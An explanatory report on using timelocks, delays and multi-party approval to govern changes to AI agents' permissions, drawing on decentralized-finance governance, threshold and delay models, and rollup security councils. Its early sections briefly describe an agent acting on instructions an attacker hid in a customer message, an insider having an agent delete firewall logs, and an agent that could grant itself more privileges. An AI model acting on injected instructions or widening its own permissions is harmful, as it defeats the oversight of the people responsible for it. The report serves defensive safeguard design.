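# Delay and multi-party approval as safeguards for changing an AI agent's permissions

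## What a permission change is, and how timelocks and multi-party approval work

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, plans steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and a procurement agent reads contracts and pays suppliers. What an agent can do depends on its model's skill and its permissions. Permissions cover the tools the agent may call, the data it may read or alter, the passwords and other credentials it holds, and the money it may spend. People set these permissions when they deploy the agent and change them later, often because a new task needs more access.

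One safeguard for such changes requires several parties to agree, and another makes an agreed change wait for a fixed time before it takes effect. Decentralized finance, which consists of lending and trading services that run as public programs, has used both since about 2019 to protect large sums of money. Thieves have looked for weaknesses, and the public record shows how the safeguards have held up under attack.

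### Permissions and permission changes

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, written as a pair such as (read, customer database). An agent's effective authority is the set of all pairs it can carry out, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach. That set is often larger than anyone intended. In the paper's example, a coding assistant is asked to summarise the open issues of one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The task needs only two read-only tools, but an ordinary broad access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and lets it use them in every project its user can open.

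A company might use a software agent to diagnose faults in its online shop. The agent can read the live production database, which holds customers' orders, but a human engineer makes the corrections. Now the agent requests write access. The engineer could approve a single correction, such as changing the status of one stuck order, which would leave the agent's permissions unchanged. Or the engineer could add (write, production database) to the agent's set of permissions, which would let it alter any row in any session without asking. If the agent makes 200 writes a day, that one decision will have authorised 18,000 writes after 90 days, none of which the engineer saw. Some may come from a newer model, and some from instructions that an attacker hid in a customer's message.

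A permission change is a change to what an agent may do from now on. A grant widens the agent's permissions, and a restriction narrows, pauses or removes them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "grant" in a similar way, for authority that a user delegates under stated conditions, but it uses "approval" for both confirming one sensitive operation and expanding a grant. An approval that expands a grant is a permission change, and it affects far more than confirming one operation does.

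In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the two decisions appear together on the screen. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes", which runs the command once, or add "don't ask again", which also saves a rule allowing commands that begin the same way. That rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the code repository, whereas permission to modify files lapses when the session ends. The program around the model enforces these rules, so an instruction to the model cannot loosen them. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it.

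Software can also turn approval of a single action into a permission change without telling the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Two of them update their policies based on the user's choices to allow or deny actions, but don't let the user prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that such systems assume a one-time decision holds in all future circumstances.

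Broad permissions can cause harm even when an agent does exactly what someone asks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that has write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Write access to the shop's database carries the same danger. The danger is greater if the database also stores permissions, because the agent could then grant itself more. The agencies want organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "meta-permissions" for rules about which permissions a party may hand to others. Delay and multi-party approval are rules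 of this kind.

### The parts of decentralized finance that matter here

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that runs when someone sends it a transaction and can hold money. Users prove that a transaction is theirs by signing it with a private key, a secret code that works like a password. Whoever has the key controls the account. A protocol, here, is a set of smart contracts that together provide one service, such as loans.

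Many smart contracts are upgradeable so that programmers can repair and extend them. Users send requests to a proxy contract, which forwards them to a second contract that contains the logic. The holder of an administrator key can point the proxy at different logic, which changes how the service behaves while leaving the deposits in place. The holder, or a thief who copies the key, can also substitute logic that sends every deposit elsewhere. An upgrade therefore resembles a permission change quite closely, because it alters what a program may do with other people's money from then on.

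Single administrator keys are common. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts*, ran a detection tool over 244,424 contracts and found that 82,446, about a third, had at least one flaw that creates a single point of failure. More than 80% of the flaws came from management through one key. Another of the paper's six types of flaw is a management function that takes effect without delay. In a hand-labelled sample, the tool missed 14.6% of the flaws and 93.7% of its reports were correct, so the count of flaws is, if anything, slightly low. Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler (2023), in *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, add that an auditor cannot tell from a contract's code how carefully the owners guard their keys.

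Many protocols have moved authority from a single key to the holders of a governance token, a tradable asset that carries votes. People can therefore buy or borrow votes. Borrowing is especially easy with a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower takes it out and repays it within a single transaction, and the whole transaction is void if repayment fails. Anyone who can pay the fee can briefly hold a very large number of tokens. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* describes a voting contract that reads each balance from an earlier snapshot. The guide presents this as a way to prevent double voting, but it also defeats a simple flash loan, since the borrower has returned the tokens before any snapshot records them.

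### A timelock, step by step

A timelock is a rule, enforced by software, that an approved change must wait in public for a fixed time before it takes effect. The lending protocol Compound combines a timelock with a vote using its governance token, COMP, and its version 2 documentation gives the full sequence of steps. The right-hand column of the table applies the same steps to the shop's database, with invented approvers.

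| Step | Who acts in Compound | Who acts in the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | An address with at least 25,000 COMP votes posts the exact change; two days of review follow | The agent's owner files the exact request: write access to the orders table |
| Approve | COMP holders vote for three days; the change needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour | Two of three named managers sign |
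| Queue | Anyone can move the approved change into the timelock, which starts the clock | The permission software shows the request to all staff and starts the clock |
| Wait | For two days users can read the change, and withdraw if they dislike it | Staff can read the request and object |
| Cancel | The proposer, or anyone once the proposer's votes drop below 25,000 | The security team |
| Execute | Anyone, after the two days | The software adds the permission |

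The whole sequence takes at least a week, and cancellation is possible at any point before execution.

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, a ready-made timelock contract, gives every operation one of four states: unset, waiting, ready or done. It identifies each operation by a hash, a short code computed from the operation's exact contents. An edited change has a different hash and must begin its own wait, so nobody can announce a harmless change and then execute a harmful one. Cancelling an operation returns it to unset, and scheduling it again restarts the wait. The delay itself can change only through the timelock, after the usual wait. Otherwise an attacker could cut the delay to zero and then make other changes without waiting.

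The timelock contract must also hold the administrative rights over the system, because it carries out the change. If a founder keeps a spare administrator key, the founder or anyone who steals the key can bypass the delay. OpenZeppelin advises that any such extra administrator give up the role as soon as the initial set-up is complete. MakerDAO's *Governance Module* describes an earlier design that provides no way to bypass the delay. That design puts the vote, the pause and the change in three separate contracts, and the contract that makes the change can run only once.

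The exit window is the time between the announcement of a change and its effect, during which users can withdraw. Its usefulness depends on how long a withdrawal takes. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions and settles them on the Ethereum blockchain, and moving money back to Ethereum is slow. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* therefore imposes one waiting period on Arbitrum and another on Ethereum, so that users who start withdrawing can finish before the change takes effect.

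### Multisigs, token votes, guardians and councils

An m-of-n multisig is an account that acts only when at least m of its n keyholders sign. The threshold is the number or share of approvers who must agree. In Safe, a widely used account software, someone drafts a transaction and each owner who agrees signs it. The contract then computes a hash of the transaction, confirms that every signer is a current owner and validates each signature. The transaction goes through only if the number of valid approvals meets the threshold. Adding or removing an owner, or changing the threshold, is also a transaction that needs the current threshold of signatures.

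Safe owners can also enable a module, a separate contract that may then act through the account without any owner's signature. Enabling a module is a permission change, but it requires the same m signatures as approving a single payment.

Raising m makes it harder for a thief to pass a change but easier for owners to block one. A thief needs m keys, while n − m + 1 owners who refuse or have lost their keys can block every change. In a 3-of-5 account both numbers are three, and in a 9-of-12 account they are nine and four. Lamby and colleagues list slower reaction and worse usability among the drawbacks of a multisig, and note that attackers have exploited contracts by obtaining the keys of several privileged users.

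A token vote replaces the fixed list of keyholders with everyone who owns the token. Owners vote themselves or delegate their votes to a representative. The contract fixes each voter's weight at the snapshot and keeps the vote open for a set period. A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and meets the quorum, the minimum number of votes for the result to count. OpenZeppelin gives 4% of the token supply as the usual quorum. At that level, a single holder with 4% of the tokens can pass any proposal if nobody else votes. Quorum capture means one party gaining enough votes or signatures to pass a change alone, by purchase, loan, deception or theft of keys.

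A guardian is a person or small group who can pause a system or cancel a waiting change but cannot make new grants. Compound's pause guardian, a multisig, can switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations. It cannot switch them back on, and it cannot stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing. ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, has a 4-of-8 "Security Council" that is a guardian by this definition because it can only cancel proposals. Since 24 July 2026, anyone has been able to disable this power permanently.

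A full security council is a standing multisig that can change a protocol in an emergency without the ordinary delay. Arbitrum DAO's council has 12 elected members. In a security emergency, nine of them can install any software upgrade immediately, but they must later publish a report justifying it. Routine upgrades also need nine signatures, but the waiting periods apply. Four members could block a decision by refusing to sign, and the DAO's constitution advises against electing more than three from one organisation.

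At the shop, the guardian might be the engineer on night duty, who can revoke the agent's write access but cannot restore it. A security council would be a few senior people who can grant access immediately for urgent repairs. Both are meant to shorten the containment time, which is the time from when an incident is detected to when an emergency measure takes effect.

### What each safeguard is for

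Requiring approval from several parties prevents a single malicious or mistaken party from changing permissions. If two of three managers must sign for write access, neither a bribed manager nor a thief with one manager's laptop can grant it alone. The protection weakens when approvers make the same errors. For example, three managers who all rely on the same summary of a request will tend to miss whatever it omits. The effective number of approvers measures this loss as the number of independent approvers who would provide the same information as the group with correlated errors. Protection also weakens through approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as they face more of them.

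Delay gives everyone else time to notice and object. A database administrator who reads the queue may see that the orders table also contains refund instructions, which neither signatory knew. But a timelock doesn't assess the change, so if nobody reads the queue, or if those who read it can neither cancel the change nor leave, a harmful grant does the same damage two days later. Delay also holds up good changes, including repairs, so protocols add guardians and councils, which bring their own risks.

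### Why the financial record is useful evidence

Companies seldom publish who approved a change to an internal system or how long it waited. On a public blockchain, anyone can read the rules in the contract's code and look up every proposal, vote and signature, along with its time. An investigator can then work out whether a stolen vote passed because the delay was too short or because nobody objected during it. These cases also involve real attackers who choose their own methods and risk their own money, whereas subjects in a laboratory experiment follow a script.

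The amounts stolen can also be counted. Lamby and colleagues cite losses of at least $3.24 billion across decentralized finance from April 2018 to April 2022, and $1.3 billion in 44 thefts during 2021 that exploited privileged accounts. Lin and colleagues cite more than 14 incidents of this type in the third quarter of 2023, which cost over $204 million. The figures for privileged accounts come from CertiK, a firm that sells security audits, and the totals depend on which thefts it attributes to that cause, though anyone can check the individual transactions.

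Smart contracts follow fixed code and AI agents do not, so the lessons transfer less directly. Recorded losses are also much better evidence of how these safeguards fail than of how often they work, because a theft leaves a record of the transaction and the amount, but an attacker who saw a two-day timelock and chose another target leaves none.

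## Mathematical models of how many should approve and how long to wait

A mathematical model can estimate how many more attacks a higher threshold or a longer delay would have stopped, which a record of thefts doesn't show. The model relies on a few assumptions, such as how often an attacker gains control of one signer. Its estimates depend heavily on whether signers fail separately or together, and on how quickly somebody notices a bad change.

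### How the threshold affects theft and blocked changes

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining control of any given signer during a year, by stealing the key or by bribing or deceiving its holder. Suppose also that the signers are independent, so that losing one makes the loss of another no more likely. The chance that the attacker controls exactly j of the n signers is then

C(n, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(n − j)

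where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. Adding up the results from j = m to j = n gives the chance that the attacker can pass a change alone. For a 3-of-5 account the sum is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.86%. A 2-of-5 account gives 8.1%. A 9-of-12 account, the size of Arbitrum's security council, gives about one in six million.

The same formula gives the group's availability. If each signer is unreachable 10% of the time, then 2.6% of the time four or more are unreachable at once and a 9-of-12 group cannot act. At night or during a holiday, each signer might be unreachable 30% of the time, and the group would then fail to gather nine signatures about half the time.

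| Scheme | Attacker can pass a change (independent signers) | The same, with a 2% common cause | Change blocked, each signer unreachable 10% of the time | Change blocked, each signer unreachable 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 0.05% | 3.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 16% |
| 9-of-12 | 0.00002% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 51% |

The third column drops the assumption that signers are independent. They may use the same signing software, work for the same employer or read transactions on the same web page. If there is a 2% chance that one such shared weakness gives the attacker every signer at once, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × (the independent risk). No threshold, even 12-of-12, can bring that below 2%. With independent signers, moving from 3-of-5 to 9-of-12 cuts the risk about 50,000-fold. With the shared weakness, the same move cuts the risk only from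 2.8% to 2.0%, and the group is three times as likely to be unable to act.

Reliability engineers have long studied failures that share a cause. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, include "lethal-shock" models, in which one event disables every component, among the standard models for safety assessment. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which concerns digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. To estimate it, engineers grade a system in eight categories and add up the scores. The beta factor ranges from 0.001 for a system with the best grade in every category to 0.3 for one with the worst.

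In the example above, each signer's total risk is 11.8%, of which 2 points are shared, so the beta factor is 0.17. With the best grades, the shared risk would shrink to about 0.012%, which is still more than 100 times the chance that an attacker takes nine signers one by one. These grades also describe equipment that fails by accident, whereas a thief looks for whatever the signers have in common. To reduce the shared risk further, a group has to remove shared weaknesses, for example by using different devices and different software to check each transaction.

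### Ray and Saraswathi's optimal threshold

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that best balances theft against lockout. An owner keeps bitcoin worth V in an m-of-n account. Write t for the threshold as a share, m/n, u for the chance that the owner can gather enough signatures, and s for the chance that a thief can. If the owner cannot reach the threshold, the money is lost whether or not a thief takes it. If both can reach it, the model gives the thief an even chance of getting there first. The expected loss is therefore

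V × [½us + (1 − u)]

Both chances equal 1 at a threshold of zero and fall as it rises:

u = 1 − at²/2 and s = 1 − bt²/2

Here a measures how fast a higher threshold locks out the owner, and b how fast it locks out the thief. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

t* = √((b − a)/(ab))

The formula requires b to exceed a, so a higher threshold must hinder the thief more than the owner. (The paper's appendix mistakenly prints an extra 2 in the denominator.) At a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is √0.6, or about 0.77, which is close to 3-of-4 or 9-of-12.

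An owner who moves the keys to a safe should raise the threshold, even though the keys are now better protected. Each additional required signature hinders the thief more than before, while the inconvenience to the owner is the same. With a = 1, increasing b from 1.5 to 2.5 raises the optimal threshold from 0.58 to 0.77.

The example's numbers are unrealistic, so the figure of 0.77 is not a recommendation. At that threshold the owner is locked out 30% of the time, the thief gathers enough signatures 25% of the time, and the expected loss is 39% of the money. Above a threshold of about 0.89, the thief's probability of success becomes negative. The directions of the effects are more useful than the values. Permission changes also favour higher thresholds, because a blocked grant can usually wait until a signer comes back, whereas lost bitcoin cannot be recovered. The loss from a lockout is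 therefore much smaller than V.

Ray and Saraswathi treat schemes with the same ratio, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equal, though they acknowledge that these may differ in practice and leave the question to later research. The binomial formula shows a large difference. If each signer independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, an attacker gains enough signers with probability 2.8% under 2-of-3 and 0.13% under 4-of-6. If each signer is instead unreachable 10% of the time, the smaller group is blocked 2.8% of the time and the larger one 1.6%. The larger group does better on both measures because independent failures tend to average out. If there is also a 2% chance that a common cause compromises every signer at once, the attacker's chances rise to 4.7% and 2.1%, and most of the larger group's relative advantage against theft disappears.

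The model also assumes that the owner's access and the thief's access are independent. This assumption affects only the chance that both reach the threshold, which must be between 0 and 25% at the example's optimum. The expected loss is therefore between 30% and 42.5% of V, compared with 39% under independence. Correlation between signers is a more serious problem, because it would keep s from falling as the threshold rises.

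Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, model each key separately. A key can be safe, lost, leaked (both owner and attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). If two keys each have a 10% chance of loss and either is enough to sign, the owner succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 90% with one key. But if one key has a 10% chance of being lost and the other a 10% chance of being leaked, no rule for combining them does better than 90%. Counting signers without considering how each is likely to fail can therefore overstate the benefit of adding one.

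Ray and Saraswathi extend their model to thresholds that change over time. They call the date of the change a timelock, a word that elsewhere in this field means a waiting period. In their example, two of a company's three top executives must sign. After a year, any one of them can sign alone, and after five years the chairman can act alone, in case all three keys are lost.

The extended model multiplies u by e^(−λt) and s by e^(−γt), where t now stands for time, so both chances decay. If only the owner's chance decays, the best threshold stays constant. If the thief's chance also decays, but more slowly, the threshold should fall. With a = 1, b = 2.5 and yearly decay rates of 0.1 for the owner and 0.02 for the thief, the formulas give a threshold of about 0.71 for the first 17 years and about 0.21 after that. If the thief's chance grows faster than the owner's declines, the threshold should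 rise. This last case may fit a permission-approval group better, because its members expose their keys by using them often.

### The effective number of approvers

Approvers also make errors of judgement, and their errors tend to coincide. Let r be the correlation of their errors, which is 0 if each errs independently and 1 if they always err together. A group of n approvers is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

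independent ones. The formula comes from comparing variances, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out. If each approver errs at rate e, the share of an independent group that errs on a request has variance e(1 − e)/n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the size of the independent group with the same variance.

If the correlation between approvers is r = 0.3, five approvers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and twelve to about 2.8. Adding more approvers never raises this number above 1/r, or about 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula to estimate that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) put 21 AI judge configurations at about 2.6. The formula assumes that every pair is about equally correlated, which would be wrong for, say,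 ten colleagues from one team and two outsiders.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models the correlation between votes as the effect of an "opinion leader", whom each voter copies with probability π and otherwise ignores. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². Twelve approvers who follow a senior engineer's view half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25 and are equivalent to 3.2 independent approvers. If they follow it 30% of the time, they are equivalent to 6.0. A written summary that all of them read could have the same influence as a leader.

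The effective number of independent signers works well for majority votes but badly for high thresholds. In the earlier example with a 2% common cause, the correlation between two signers' compromises is about 0.15, so twelve signers are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. With the same individual risk, an attacker would compromise three of four independent signers 0.6% of the time and four of five 0.09% of the time. The true risk for a 9-of-12 threshold is 2.0%. Matching the variance misses the rare event that compromises every signer at once, so a group with a high threshold should estimate its common causes directly.

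### How long a change should wait

A delay can help even when an attacker has all the required signatures, provided that somebody else can object in time. Mouallem and Eyal prove that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, warning the owner adds nothing to security, because for every scheme that exchanges messages, some rule based only on which keys a person presents does at least as well. This is no longer true when there is a guaranteed waiting time. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies such schemes, including one in which a bank emails a customer about a transfer and allows a period to abort it.

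A simple model can show how long the wait should be. It is an original illustration, not a published result. Let q be the probability that an approved change is bad and L the loss if it takes effect. People notice a bad change at a constant rate k per hour, so the mean time to notice is 1/k hours, and whoever notices cancels it. Each hour of waiting costs a good change c. After a delay of T hours, a bad change remains unnoticed with probability e^(−kT). The expected cost per change is

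qLe^(−kT) + (1 − q)cT

One more hour of waiting reduces the first term by about kqLe^(−kT) and adds (1 − q)c to the second. The best delay is the point where these are equal:

T* = (1/k) ln(kqL / ((1 − q)c))

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero, because even the first hour costs more than it saves.

Suppose one approved change in 1,000 is bad, the loss from a bad change would be $10 million, and each hour of waiting costs $50. With no delay, the expected loss is $10,000 per change. If people take 12 hours on average to notice a bad change, the best delay is about 34 hours, and the expected cost, including waiting, falls to about $2,290. If they take ten days on average, the best delay is zero. The table gives the best delay for other noticing times.

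| Mean time to notice a bad change | Best delay | Expected cost per change at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | $310 |
| 12 hours | 34 hours | $2,290 |
| 1 day | 51 hours | $3,740 |
| 3 days | 74 hours | $7,270 |
| 5 days | 61 hours | $9,060 |
| 10 days | none | $10,000 |

As the mean time to notice a bad change increases, the best delay at first gets longer, because people need more time. Once the mean passes about three days, the best delay gets shorter, because each hour of waiting catches so few bad changes. The best delay reaches zero when the mean is about 200 hours.

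The exact length of the delay matters little near the optimum. In the 12-hour case, a delay of 24 or 48 hours costs only about 12% more than the best one, though a full week costs $8,390 per change. The size of the possible loss also has a modest effect because it appears inside the logarithm, so a loss ten times as large adds about 28 hours to the best delay.

Better approval reduces the need for delay. If the approvers let through a tenth as many bad changes, q falls to 0.0001 and the best delay drops from 34 hours to 6. An urgent repair may also shorten the best delay, because it raises c, the cost of each hour of waiting. At $1,000 an hour, the best delay in the 12-hour case is zero, which is why protocols create emergency powers.

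### Why an unwatched delay is only a cost

If nobody reads the queue, or if its readers can do nothing about a bad change, k is effectively zero. The expected loss is then qL + (1 − q)cT, which rises with every hour of delay.

The outcome is nearly the same when bad changes are noticed slowly. If noticing takes ten days on average, a two-day delay stops about 18% of bad changes, but its expected cost is about $590 more per change than with no delay. Doubling the delay would make this worse, but halving the time to notice would make a delay worthwhile.

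Some bad changes may look harmless however long people study them. If half of all bad changes are like this, a delay of about 25 hours is still worthwhile in the 12-hour case to catch the other half. But the expected cost can't fall below $5,000 per change, because waiting longer doesn't help people recognise the changes that look harmless.

A constant k is also unrealistic, and attackers can exploit the variation. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification and research programme for the voting system of the Cardano blockchain, describes attackers who submit proposals during holidays, at weekends or after a rush of other proposals, when fewer people vote and a smaller group can pass a change. Fewer people read the queue at those times, too. If nobody looks between Friday evening and Monday morning, a 34-hour delay that starts when they leave ends before anyone has seen the request.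 To still give reviewers 34 hours after that 60-hour gap, the delay would have to be about 94 hours, or its clock would have to run only while somebody is on duty.

Attacks on software packages, the reusable code that programmers download, provide real data on how long malicious changes go unnoticed. Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, which automated tools then install. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits at least three days by default before suggesting a new version. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of packages with more than 2 billion weekly downloads, and the malicious versions stayed up for about two hours. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents in which a delay could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. *package managers need to cool down*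 (2026) reports a separate review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

These cases overstate how fast people notice bad code in general, because widely reported attacks are often the ones somebody caught. GitHub concedes that a delay does little against a dormant backdoor. For ordinary security flaws, *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw, which is too long for any practical delay to catch such flaws.

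The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to discover the attack first. If everyone waited and only victims noticed attacks, k would fall towards zero. In a forum discussion of the essay, a commenter who said they had written an earlier post in favour of delays replied that security companies find much of the malware by scanning new releases, and are paid to do so quickly. On this account, attacks still have victims, but timely discovery doesn't depend on them.

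An agent cannot use a pending permission until the delay ends, so the change has not yet harmed anyone, and people can notice a problem only by reading the request. Outsiders with money at stake may read requests in a public protocol, but a company's internal queue has no such readers, so the company has to assign someone to read it. The company can estimate k by placing harmless test requests in the queue and recording how long people take to object.

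Few organisations seem to use mathematical models to choose delays. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied how popular projects set Dependabot's delay before it had a three-day default. Of the general delays they found, 64.3% were seven days. Of the 75 projects that adopted a delay purely for security, 43 did so after an automated checking tool warned them that they had none.

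## The delays and thresholds that deployed protocols use

How long a change should wait depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad one, and few organisations know how long that takes. Protocols that hold large sums have had to choose a delay anyway. Researchers compared 26 of them and found that the most common timelock was two days. One public standard calls for 30 days, and the lending protocol MakerDAO has changed its delay at least ten times since 2019.

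### The usual timelock is two days

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, governs a protocol or a shared treasury through votes on a blockchain. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) records the settings of 26 DAOs as of 31 March 2024, including the largest on Ethereum and some small ones. It has a timelock entry for 18 of them.

| Timelock | Number of DAOs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
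| 1 day | 2 |
| 2 days | 12 |
| 3 days | 2 |
| 7 days | 1 |
| No entry | 8 |

The paper gives these figures in blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, but they make sense only as seconds. Compound's entry is 172,800, which would be 24 days in blocks but is two days in seconds, the delay given in Compound's own documentation. MakerDAO has no entry, but its delay on that date was 16 hours, so an empty entry doesn't mean that changes take effect at once.

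Twelve DAOs with the same two-day delay probably did not each decide independently that two days is right. Feichtinger and colleagues note that new DAOs often borrow code from older ones, and that Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin all use contracts based on Compound's. All three also have Compound's two-day timelock.

Even if every DAO had chosen its delay independently, common practice would not prove that two days is enough, because the comparison does not include how quickly people notice a bad proposal. In the earlier worked example, two days was close to the best delay when noticing took a day on average, but worse than no delay when it took ten days. People may well be paying little attention, since on average only 5% of a DAO's tokens took part in its last five votes. Comparing thefts at DAOs with short and long timelocks would not show whether two days is enough either, because the DAOs also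 differ in how much money they hold and how many people watch them, and thieves consider both when choosing targets.

Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that a longer timelock makes an attack with bought votes riskier, even if nobody reads the proposal. In protocols such as Compound, the proposal can be cancelled if the attacker's votes fall below the minimum needed to propose, so the attacker must keep at least that many during the wait. A longer wait exposes the attacker to a fall in the token's price and makes the profit harder to predict.

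Many DAOs have a proposal delay before the vote as well as a timelock after it. The proposal delay is the time between posting a proposal and taking the snapshot that fixes each voter's weight. At least nine of the 26 set it to a single block, about 12 seconds, which is enough to defeat a simple flash loan. But most of these DAOs count only tokens that their owners have delegated, to a representative or to themselves, before the snapshot. Owners who haven't delegated and first see a hostile proposal after those 12 seconds are too late to vote on it.

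In Strike, a lending protocol in the sample, two addresses each held more tokens than all the delegated votes together. The owner of either could have delegated those tokens, posted a proposal and held a majority one block later. The vote would then have run for about 2.4 days, but the other voters could not have won. The two-day timelock that followed would have helped only if somebody had the power to cancel the proposal or users had time to take their money out.

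Some of the DAOs have a guardian who can cancel proposals. Feichtinger and colleagues count this as both a protection and a risk. A trustworthy guardian can stop a malicious proposal, but a guardian who cancels freely decides which proposals can succeed. Badly written code can also give the guardian access to the treasury.

### Rules for a security council

Public standards give more guidance on who should approve a change than the settings of individual DAOs do. L2BEAT rates rollups, a type of network that includes Arbitrum, from Stage 0 to Stage 2, and users have to trust fewer people at each stage. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires that nobody be able to block withdrawals from a Stage 1 rollup indefinitely or push through a false one, unless the rollup's software has a bug or an attacker gains control of at least 75% of its security council.

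The council must have at least eight members and a threshold of 75%, so the smallest council allowed is 6-of-8. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining control of each signer and that each signer is unreachable 10% of the time. If the signers are independent, the attacker has about a one in 43,000 chance of being able to pass a change, and the council cannot act 3.8% of the time. A 9-of-12 council has the same 75% threshold and is both harder to take over and more often able to act, but a weakness shared by all its members would remove most of its advantage against theft.

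L2BEAT's rules partly address this problem. L2BEAT counts all the addresses one organisation controls as a single member, and sets the threshold at the smallest number of organisations that could gather enough signatures. Suppose a company holds two of the 12 keys in a 9-of-12 account and ten other organisations hold one each. The company and seven of the others can reach nine signatures, so the real threshold is 8-of-11, or 73%, and the council falls short.

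The members should also be diverse, possibly coming from different companies and countries, and the rollup must publish their names or pseudonyms. Those rules make it harder for one employer or one court to control the council. All the members could still check transactions with the same software, which could expose every key to the same weakness.

According to Base, a rollup run by the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Stage 1 also requires a council to have enough members from outside the operator to block a change. Base's council needs nine of 12 votes to approve a change, so any four members can block one. Coinbase has one vote, and as of February 2026 six other organisations and five individuals had the rest. Coinbase therefore needs eight other members to pass an upgrade and three to block one.

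That arithmetic overstates the outsiders' independence from Base. At least three of the six organisations run their services on Base or rely on it. One of the individuals used to work in Coinbase's legal team, and another was a core contributor to Base. The selection criteria include strong alignment with Base's mission. Such members have good reason to protect the network from a thief, and they understand what they are signing. But they may find it harder to refuse an upgrade that Coinbase wants, and a rule that counts organisations does not account for this.

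Base also tries to keep the council able to act. Members sign a test message at regular intervals to show that they still control their keys, and they take security training at the start of each term. The terms of the two groups end three months apart, so the whole council doesn't turn over at once.

L2BEAT combines the threshold with an exit window. At Stage 1, anyone outside the council who can upgrade the rollup, such as a DAO, must first give users at least seven days to leave. This rule doesn't apply to the council's own upgrades, so the threshold is the main protection against a bad one. At Stage 2, users must have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, even one that a DAO has voted for. The council may step in at this stage only for errors that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. L2BEAT justifies the 30 days as ample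 time for users to react and withdraw, but gives no calculation for the number.

### Working out a delay from its parts

L2BEAT has published its step-by-step reasoning for another of its delays, the challenge period for optimistic rollups. Rollups of this kind, such as Arbitrum and Base, post their results to Ethereum, where the results count as correct unless somebody proves an error within a fixed time. The challenge period is related to a timelock on permission changes, but it delays withdrawals while others check a calculation and doesn't involve a change to anyone's powers.

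The minimum used to be seven days, to guard against an extreme attack on Ethereum. A malicious majority of validators, the participants who decide which transactions enter the ledger, could keep out a proof of error until the challenge period ended. The honest participants would then have to fork the network, continuing with a version of the ledger that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allowed six days to detect the attack and agree on, build and start the fork, plus one day to submit the proof.

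In 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum to five days for Stage 1. It no longer requires protection from a malicious majority at that stage, because users already accept a likelier danger, a council that can change the software instantly. The five days consist of two parts:

- **One day for economic attacks.** An attacker could bribe the validators who assemble each block to leave the proof out. By L2BEAT's estimate, a defender facing bribes of $100 billion could still get the proof recorded within a day by offering a fee of about $14 million.
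- **Four days for network delays.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had put the upper limit for such failures at 12 hours, citing the worst incidents in the network's history. L2BEAT multiplied this by eight to allow for more severe attacks.

Stage 2 keeps the seven days, since a rollup at that stage is supposed to withstand a malicious majority too.

The evidence for the two parts differs in strength. The first comes from a model of how much an attacker would have to spend. The second relies on two incidents from 2016 and a safety factor that L2BEAT chose by judgement. A factor of four would give a total of three days, and Buterin thought that one or two days would be enough at this stage. Because L2BEAT shows its working, a critic can dispute the factor of eight directly, which isn't possible with a bare figure of two days.

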